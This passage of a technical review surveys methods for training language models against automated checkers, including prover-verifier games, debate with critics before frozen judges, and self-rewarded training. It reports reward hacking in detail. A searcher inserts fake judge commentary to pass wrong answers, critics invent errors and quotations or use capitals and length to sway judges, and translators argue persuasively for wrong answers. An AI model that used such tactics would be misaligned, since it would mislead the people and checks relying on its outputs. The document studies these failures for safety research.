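$$R_{\text{translator}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[r(v_f, f) + r(v_s, 1 - c_s)\bigr]$$

The searcher's utility is the same as in the earlier game, except that f replaces c in the helpful role. The faithful translator therefore doesn't have to solve the problem. Kim and Lee prove that, if the checker commits first, a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the checker is complete and sound. The proof again relies on a checker that can reach zero loss, so a language model isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium either.

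When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer. In the theory, this does no harm at equilibrium because the checker rejects the translation. The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice is meant to discourage persuasive translations of wrong answers, but it does so only partly. The translator writes four versions of each solution. If the solver is wrong, a version that scores above the group's average is penalized in proportion to how far above it scores, and a version at or below the average gets −2. Kim and Lee rescale the scores so that no version can be more than about 1.7 above the average. Even the most persuasive version of a wrong answer therefore gets more than −2, while a version that makes the mistake obvious is likely to get −2.

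### Why the accuracy was preserved

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters) for the solver and the translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the checker. They ran eight rounds of training and tested the results on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator from the decoupled game | 56.9% |
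| Searcher from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the decoupled system lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, because the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The game's success depends on whether the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They report from sample outputs that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

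One of their samples shows why a shorter solution may not be easier to check. In the problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 168. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then adds 42 and 126. The faithful translator's round 8 version calculates 126 but leaves out the addition before giving 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. To tell which is right, a checker has to work out the addition itself, although the solver had written it down. A single example can't show how common this is.

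The comparison with the ordinary game also has limits. The 34.7-point gap, 57.0% against 22.3%, is much larger than the 20-point gap in the 2024 work. Kim and Lee reproduced the earlier method with different models, a different training algorithm and several changes to speed it up. They stopped it in round 4, when the sneaky searcher could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The ordinary searcher also had to write a checkable solution directly, while the decoupled system had the solver's working to start from. Kim and Lee say this missing chain of thought could be another main cause of the gap. A fairer test would let the ordinary searcher reason privately before writing its solution, use the same models for both methods, and have people judge the results.

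### Legibility in newer reasoning models

Those experiments used models that are now old or small. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar tension in 12 open models trained to reason before answering. They used only problems that the stronger models had all solved. They gave weaker models the beginning of a reasoning text, cut off at many lengths, and measured how often those models could finish the problem correctly. A text that spells out each necessary step should help more than one that skips steps.

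Across the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to produce reasoning that was somewhat less useful to weaker models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and ranked first for usefulness. The models with the shortest reasoning ranked in the middle or lower, which is another reason not to treat brevity as a sign of legibility.

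This study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that training for accuracy made their reasoning less useful. It also measures the reasoning text, not a solution rewritten for a reader. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the same measure predicts how well weak models can verify mathematics and logic, but the relation was weaker for questions that depend on facts.

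### The need for correct answers in training

Both versions of the game require known correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed answer keys to label the checker's examples and to check whether each solution fitted its role. Kim and Lee needed them to train the solver and the checker, and to give the sneaky translator the answer it had to avoid. Without a reliable key, a developer could mistakenly reward the sneaky searcher for a correct solution and then teach the checker to reject it. Training by debate, in which a critic argues against the searcher before a fixed judge, can work without labels.

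The answer keys in these experiments also cover only the final answer, so even a sound checker may accept a right answer reached through flawed steps. Applying the game to proofs would require labels for the arguments themselves.

A developer might train a checker on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. The game could help if resisting many kinds of deception teaches the checker habits that also work on the new problems. Kirchner and colleagues thought training on varied problems might achieve this, but they used only one dataset and did not test the idea.

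## Paying a critic to oppose the searcher before a fixed judge

In debate training, the searcher writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a frozen judge reads both and decides whether the searcher's answer is correct. The searcher earns the reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns it otherwise. Unlike prover-verifier games, debate training doesn't need an answer key.

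Earlier work such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) aimed to make the judge more accurate. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a reading question, and half the time that answer was wrong. Newer experiments let the searcher choose its own answer and measure whether its answers improve. After training, the developer keeps the searcher's first response and discards the rest of the debate.

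### Why colluding does not pay

Let J(x, y, z) be the chance that the judge accepts solution y to problem x after reading criticism z. The searcher's reward r estimates this chance and the critic receives 1 − r, so training aims at

$$\max_{\text{searcher}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x, y, z)\bigr]$$

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the searcher and critic can't raise their total by colluding. This matters most when one model plays both roles. If the critic also received r, the model could learn to write convincing wrong solutions and then praise them.

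Suppose the searcher submits the ten-case proof that n² + n is always even, and the judge votes eight times. If the critic praises the proof and seven votes accept it, the critic gets a reward of 0.125. If the critic points out that ten cases don't cover every n and only two votes accept the proof, it gets 0.75. Training makes the second response more likely, and the searcher's reward for the proof drops from 0.875 to 0.25.

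For each problem, Kenton and colleagues' system picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the sampled turn affects the update. This compares the critic with itself on the same solution, so it gets no credit for facing one that is easy to criticize.

Kenton and colleagues point out in a post about the work that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Under opposed rewards, a critic that spares the searcher gets a lower reward, but a model that already had another aim could accept that and help a wrong answer through. Kenton and colleagues assume that training starts from models that don't do this.

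Effort isn't enough unless true criticism also moves the judge more than false criticism does. The searcher learns from the difference between the judge's acceptance of correct and wrong solutions, and a critic can widen or erase that difference. The figures in this table are invented.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
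| Finds real errors | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Bluffs, with more success against wrong solutions | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Bluffs successfully against everything | 5% | 5% | None |

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a study by Kenton and colleagues that compares debate with the frozen-judge baseline described earlier. The researchers used problems like those of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, half for training and half for validation. The judge, the smaller of the two Gemini models, could solve about two thirds of them. The searcher started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it was scoring.

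The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The critic could reason privately at any length, but its visible criticism had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The study includes three runs of the baseline, four of debate, and one in which the searcher's reward came from the reference answers.

To measure the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

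$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts 69 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.93, while the MCC falls to 0.33. Accuracy falls only from 87% to 75%, which makes the decline look milder. Even a judge that accepted all 100 answers would be right 70% of the time.

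The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The searcher's accuracy rose, peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

### What the searcher learned without a critic

The baseline searcher learned to add commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

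In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The searcher assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and gets typed first, and it answered 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The solution then quoted an imaginary critic who couldn't find flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted it after it closed with "Confident. I'm right."

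Such commentary works on any problem, like the error shared by every question in Li and colleagues' multiplication task. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this in the rewards. The searcher got much higher rewards on training problems than on new ones when reference answers were used, but the gap was far smaller when a judge was used. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses carry over from problem to problem more easily than mathematical skill does.

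The searcher trained by debate still took shortcuts, but it didn't show the same hacking. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86, just below the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that this value required three positive roots from a cubic equation that has only one real root. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the searcher.

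Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the searcher hacked it faster in a preliminary test. Pairwise judging had helped V1, but there hidden tests supplied the labels. Making the searcher write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster.

### Where the 45% comes from

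The searcher's peak accuracy on validation problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% under debate and 77.3% with reference answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is about two points, which is smaller than the percentage suggests. The percentage also depends on the single run with reference answers. If that run's true peak were at the low end of its uncertainty range, about 75.9%, the same two points would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

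Debate's main advantage, which a comparison of peaks leaves out, is that the choice of stopping point matters much less. Finding a peak requires an answer key, and a developer who needs a judge doesn't have one. With the baseline, such a developer would probably train past the peak without knowing it and lose accuracy.

Debate took longer to reach the same point. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the searcher's solutions. A steady win rate can't show whether the roles are still improving, because both might be improving together, so they also matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the searcher after about 40%. Accuracy levelled off below the figure for reference answers, and the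 reason remains unexplained.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

A further experiment used a weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in under 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The baseline searcher hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal, in which the searcher answers the critic before the verdict, slowed it further. Training with the weaker judge and a rebuttal produced a searcher nearly as accurate as the one trained by ordinary debate before the standard judge. With the standard judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary runs.

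The debates were poor. In front of the weak judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the searcher had misread the problem. When the searcher could reply, it wrote in capitals and made accusations too. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the debates were longer.

The judge probably needs some minimum level of capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without any training. Debate improved on consultancy, in which one model argues its case unopposed, only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

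Kenton and colleagues also prompted the searcher to give wrong answers that looked right, and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. Early on, the critic missed blatant errors or accepted flawed mathematics. The searcher soon abandoned its instruction, because solving the problem earned more reward, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. With the weak judge, the critic kept inventing errors, which its reward did nothing to discourage. Prompting is a mild test, and does not show how a model that had learned to mislead in training would behave.

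### How the critic games the judge

The critic's reward, 1 − r, doesn't depend on whether its criticism is true. When a solution is correct, a critic that says so gets 0 if all eight votes accept the solution, while one that falsely argues against it and changes a single vote gets 0.125. In most of the debate runs, the prompt called the critic an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

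In preliminary runs without word limits, this incentive ruined the training. The critic wrote much longer text and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. With almost every solution losing, the searcher's rewards no longer separated correct solutions from wrong ones, and its accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces a critic that hacks the judge by default, unless something restricts the players.

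Kenton and colleagues report that even with word limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" in the solution. At 150 words it was more aggressive than at lower limits and sometimes dominated the game, though the searcher's accuracy did not drop. The critic also has the advantage of writing second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the searcher must write something that will survive any attack.

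The word limits cut useful criticism as well as bluster. A critic may need several hundred words to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a weak judge. With only 150, it may do better to pick a smaller fault that sounds worse, and the judge would then miss the subtle error. How much this harms the judging is unknown. Peak accuracy was similar in the runs with 50, 100 and 150 words, but the problems had short final answers that the judge could often work out for itself. Proofs or long reports might need more explanation.

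Kenton and colleagues tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and care only whether the searcher's first answer is right. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Their reasoning doesn't extend to a pipeline that keeps its checker, because a critic trained this way has learned to object to correct solutions, and its reports would be a poor guide for revising a proof.

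### Better answers from a misled judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a searcher and a critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The searcher's accuracy rose there too, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the searcher could no longer reply.

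A searcher can improve under these conditions because training compares its solutions with one another. In the invented table above, the bluffing critic in the third row lowers acceptance of correct solutions to 30%, but wrong ones are accepted even less often, so training still favors correct ones. If the critic keeps improving, this difference may disappear, as it apparently did in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

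Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model's starting point. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems, drawn from the easier MATH collection. Kenton and colleagues think this led them to weaken the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The length of the criticisms may also have mattered, because the same cap applied to each visible turn and so allowed criticisms several times as long as DeepMind's longest limit. No experiment has separated these explanations, and the main results from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

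### Testing the critic's claim

A developer can also use an outside validator instead of asking the judge to weigh the critic's argument. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic) by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the critic names one specific thing that is likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail, and the validator tests that claim. If the validator finds the error, the critic gets 1 and the searcher 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

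Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if output y meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as saying that the lowest value of R over all requirements is 1. Training therefore aims at

$$\max_{\text{searcher}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x, y, c)\bigr]$$

This is the debate objective with a test in place of the judge's opinion. If the critic always found a violated requirement when there was one, a single test would work as well as testing every requirement. But a real critic misses some violations, and the searcher then gets full reward for a flawed output.

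In the biography experiment, the validator checked whether the named fact appeared in the text and agreed with Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight sentences about each person, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 438,949 checks, while RLAC needed 76,800. Training against a fixed reward model, with no checks, reached 72.3%.

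With two different starting models, RLAC averaged 53.2 and 56.6 across five programming benchmarks, while a method that ran the full set of tests averaged 52.3 and 55.9. These gaps are small, but RLAC used 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the other method used about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests.

The results depend on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell slightly during training, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

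### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic while the searcher trained. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The searcher scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two problems.

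The biography results are harder to interpret. With Qwen3-4B, the searcher trained against a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained against a learning critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, partly because it wrote less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones per biography, while the other searcher averaged 21.6 and 4.8. Which is better depends on whether a reader would give up about four correct facts to avoid one wrong one.

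Kenton and colleagues report that debates with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and they conclude that training the critic is essential, but their runs were preliminary and they give no figures. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found less reason to train the critic. Instead of training, its researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 criticisms of each solution. They then selected the solutions that did best before a weaker judge.

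On the programming problems, selecting only for the judge's approval raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic eliminated the drop in accuracy. Also selecting the strongest criticisms made no clear difference, though the researchers say their method couldn't detect a small benefit.

The two findings can both be right. Selection picks among outputs the model already produces, and nothing carries over from one question to the next. In training, the searcher is trained against the same frozen critic on thousands of problems and can learn what that critic misses, as the falling detection rate in RLAC suggests. A prompted critic may therefore be enough for a short training run but fail in a long one.

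### What a critic can get away with

The table compares a critic that must persuade a judge with one whose claim a validator tests.

| What the critic does | Reward for persuading a judge | Reward when a validator tests the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Names a serious error | High if the judge follows the explanation | Full |
| Names a trivial but real error | Depends on how serious it sounds | Full |
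| Invents an error in a correct answer | Some, if the judge believes it | None, unless the validator is wrong |
| Quotes something the answer doesn't contain | Some, if the judge doesn't look | None, if the validator looks for the quotation |
| Adds length, capitals or insistence | Often more | No effect |
| Names a true fact that the validator's source gets wrong | None, if the judge knows better | Full |

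Testing removes the reward for rhetoric and leaves only the validator's errors to exploit. It also helps an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues froze the searcher and used reference answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong with reasonable accuracy, but it improved slowly when it had to lead the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A critic that knows the answer may therefore still get little reward from a judge, while a working validator would reward it immediately.

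Many faults can't be reduced to one claim that a program or an encyclopedia can settle. A summary can mislead by what it emphasizes, and a proof can rest on an idea that fails at every step. Prover-estimator debate is a proposal to keep breaking a claim into smaller ones until a trusted checker can decide one of them. A prover splits the claim, an estimator gives the probability that each part is true, and the prover picks the part whose probability it judges least accurate.

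In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles on reading-comprehension questions, with stronger models checking the final pieces. In theory, this game rewards honest provers, but the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, but their models had only one billion parameters, and the prover received at most 20 updates.

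## Retraining the checker as the searcher improves

In debate training, the judge stays frozen while the searcher's answers keep changing. A developer can retrain the judge or checker on the latest answers, but those answers need labels. If the labels come from the pipeline itself, retraining can teach the checker the pipeline's mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers would shrink from 0.58 to 0.07. When the checker's errors are random, the training signal is proportional to this gap. A searcher that improved this much would therefore learn almost nothing more from the checker, even if it hadn't learned to exploit the checker's errors.

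Training against a checker can also cause the decline. On a small artificial task in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), a checker trained on the starting model's outputs had poor accuracy on the outputs of a searcher trained against it.

### How quickly a judge ages

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from V1's) measured how judges age when no searcher is trained against them. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a mostly newer strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judge models with three methods each, on answers from either the weak or the strong group. The judge saw one correct and one wrong answer by the same model and had to pick the correct one.

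| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in points, across the nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak answers: its accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judge trained on strong answers: its accuracy on weak answers minus its accuracy on strong ones | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| Strong answers: accuracy of the judge trained on strong answers minus that of the judge trained on weak ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
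| Weak answers: accuracy of the judge trained on strong answers minus that of the judge trained on weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |

Each judge usually did best on the kind of answer it had trained on. The first row alone could mean that strong answers are harder to judge, but that would not explain why the judge trained on strong answers did worse on weak ones in eight of the nine combinations. V1's comparison with older programs also favoured fresh data.

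A developer may not need to train a new checker from scratch each time the searcher improves. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on weak answers and continued training them on strong ones. Two came within a point of a judge trained only on strong answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on. A judge retrained on the same problems every round may therefore seem more accurate than it is.

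### RL Tango: an answer key labels the checker's verdicts

*RL Tango* keeps its checker up to date by training it on the searcher's current solutions. The searcher starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the checker starts from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The checker first trains alone for 40 steps to learn the output format and reach reasonable accuracy. The main loop then works as follows:

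1. The searcher writes five solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key.
2. The checker marks every step of each solution. In a solution with K steps, a step marked correct earns 1/K and a step marked incorrect loses 1/K, so adding steps doesn't raise the maximum reward.
3. The searcher's update combines an advantage from the answer key with one from the step marks.
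4. After three searcher updates, the checker gets one. It earns 1 for a verdict that matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the format.

The combined advantage in the third step is

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

With GRPO, α decays from 0.1 to 0.001, so the step marks guide the searcher early in training, then lose nearly all their influence before the searcher has much time to exploit them.

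In early trials, the checker ended up labelling every solution incorrect, because most of them were. The remedy was to weight each of the checker's updates by the inverse square root of how common that kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was. If 10 solutions in 100 are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each incorrect one. Together, the 10 correct solutions then have a third of the weight of the other 90, up from a ninth.

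After 200 of its own steps, the searcher averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, it averaged 61.1%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary GRPO. The searcher reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 in 60 steps, though that count doesn't include training or running the checker.

Training did not reward the checker for accurate step marks, so it could have learned to give correct verdicts with meaningless marks. On ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each solution, its average score was 43.9, compared with 32.6 for the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size. It also beat a model with 72 billion parameters on the benchmark's two hardest parts. Training on verdicts evidently improved the checker's step marks, although Wang and colleagues found that such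 training made a judge's reasons worse.

A smaller experiment compared frozen and updated checkers on joining the last letters of a list of words, a task where a program can determine whether each step is right. With a frozen checker, the searcher made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below a searcher trained without any checker. With an updated checker, the searcher did best of all. But the frozen checker was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows that a bad checker hurts training. It doesn't test whether a good checker becomes unreliable as the searcher improves. A fairer test would freeze the checker after it had learned the task.

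### Cooper: choosing examples that are safe to learn from

In RL Tango, the answer key always dominates the searcher's reward. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the judge's score as the searcher's whole reward. The judge is a reward model that takes the problem, the reference answer and a response, and outputs a score without written reasons.

To train the first version, they collected 65,000 responses and kept the 58,700 on which a rule-based checker and a language model agreed. During the main run, the searcher and the judge both train in every step:

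1. The searcher writes 16 responses to each problem, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the searcher.
2. From the responses that the rule-based checker accepts, the system picks one at random as the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the rule-based checker still accepts it, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example.
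4. The judge trains to score the positive example above the negative one. If the system can't make a valid pair, it skips the problem.

The selection rule relies on the checker's verdicts only where they are dependable. On a test set, 345 of the 360 responses the checker accepted were correct, or 96%. But 204 of the 738 it rejected were also correct, so if Cooper had used rejected responses as negative examples, about 28% of them would have been correct answers. Rewriting an accepted response avoids most of this problem, because the checker had already parsed its format and a later rejection probably reflects the changed answer.

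The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen's starting model and its frozen judge, the averages are calculated from the five listed scores and differ from the printed averages of 54.9% and 38.9%.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
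| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

In the Qwen run, the frozen judge's scores jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, and the searcher's accuracy collapsed. With Cooper's updated judge, scores stayed near 0.5. Yet the two judges had similar accuracy on a fixed test, with the frozen one at 89.4% and the updated one around 89.7% throughout the run. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, test accuracy didn't indicate which judge the searcher could exploit.

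Hong and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that hacking is a fundamental problem with static reward models. The rule-based checker was also static, yet it finished only half a point behind Cooper and supplied the labels that kept Cooper's judge reliable. The assistant's negative examples are altered solutions, not the outputs that the frozen judge wrongly rewarded, so training on them may not make the judge reject something as odd as a lone brace. Cooper worked in these two runs, but its judge could still reward a new kind of hack.

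### When the majority supplies the answer

Both systems need an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning avoids this by training a model on the unlabelled problems that it has to solve. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the usual version, in which the model answers each problem many times and the most common answer becomes the label:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{y}]$$

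Here a_i is the final answer of attempt i, so the reward is 1 if that answer matches the majority answer (the most common one, even if its share is below half) and 0 otherwise. The searcher is therefore its own judge, so the judge changes whenever the searcher does.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 45% give the same wrong answer, and 15% are scattered among other wrong answers. In a batch of 20 with these proportions, the nine answers that give the most common wrong answer each receive a reward of 1. GRPO gives each of those nine an advantage of +1.11, and gives the eight correct answers and the three scattered ones −0.90 each.

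The next table assumes that each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and that the majority label always reflects the true proportions.

| Round | Leading wrong answer, which equals the average reward | Correct answer | Correct answer if an answer key set the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 26% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 10% | 84% |
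| 10 | 98% | 1.5% | 97% |

The reward column looks almost the same as the column for successful training. By round 15, the correct answer's share is 0.2%, so even 64 attempts would include it only 12% of the time. A better judge could then do little, because the attempts would usually contain no correct answer to select.

With a small sample, the outcome partly depends on luck. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, where the majority of a very large sample is correct only if more than half of all attempts are correct. Excluding the scattered answers, 47% of attempts in the example are correct. The correct answer then wins the majority vote 44% of the time with five attempts, about 32% with 65, and about 3% with 1,001, so more attempts make the wrong label more likely. But if the correct answer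 happened to win the first round, it would move ahead, at 50% to 37.5%, and later rounds would tend to reinforce it.

The method can work when the correct answer is already the model's most likely one on most problems, because training makes the model give that answer more consistently. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1 whether that answer is right or wrong.

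The method's defenders point out that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards, which *TTRL* calls a "lucky hit". If 5% of answers are correct, 15% share the leading error and 80% are scattered, the majority label correctly gives 0 to those 80%. However, the only answer it rewards is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) attributes limited gains to the same effect. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2024 AIME problems, its answers came to agree much faster under majority voting than under true labels, but the extra agreement didn't improve accuracy.

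### Collapse in self-rewarded training

Longer training can cause new failures as well as entrench the mistakes a model already makes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the majority-vote reward suddenly jumped late in training while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. The model's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply at about the same time.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples of a collapsed model's output. After 846 steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to questions about dissolving sucrose and a spinning wheel. It had worked out the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, before replacing them with 0. All its attempts agreed, so each received the full reward.

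The worked example can't fully explain this collapse, because 0 probably wasn't the leading answer to most questions at the start. Shared weights may explain the rest. Once 0 wins the vote on many questions, it resembles the error that every question shared in Li and colleagues' multiplication task. That kind of error was the hardest to remove.

The damage may be confined to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Models trained by majority vote scored about the same as before, while those rewarded for their own certainty got worse. The majority-vote models probably kept their scores because training had corrupted what they put in the answer box but left most of their reasoning intact. A person who read only the reasoning could therefore miss the failure.

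### Can the votes reveal a wrong majority?

Several methods try to prevent collapse using only the model's own answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the period when correct answers disappear from the votes. For each problem, its system tracks the leading answer's share of the votes (the match rate) and how often the leading answer has changed recently (the flip rate). The system intervenes when a wrong answer appears to be taking over.

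In the worked example, the match rate climbs from 45% to 98% and the flip rate stays at zero, but both would do the same if the leading answer were correct. These measures can show which problems training is settling on an answer to too quickly, but not whether that answer is right. Moya and colleagues reached the same conclusion about alarms that rely only on a checker's verdicts.

Another option is to use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting reduces dozens of answers to one label. A lead of 45% to 40% therefore produces the same label as a lead of 95% to 1%. Giving less weight to close votes would slow the damage in the example, though a model's answers can be nearly unanimous and wrong.

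Developers can also reward the model for keeping its answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that such a reward can keep the correct answer among the samples, but that it doesn't change how the answers rank by frequency if it treats them all alike. The wrong answer might stop at 60% of samples instead of reaching 98%, but it would still be the most common answer.

*Co-rewarding* compares answers across differently worded versions of a question and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. Rewording may expose an error caused by one phrasing, but a misconception that persists across wordings would still win the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

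### Bringing in tools and outside labels

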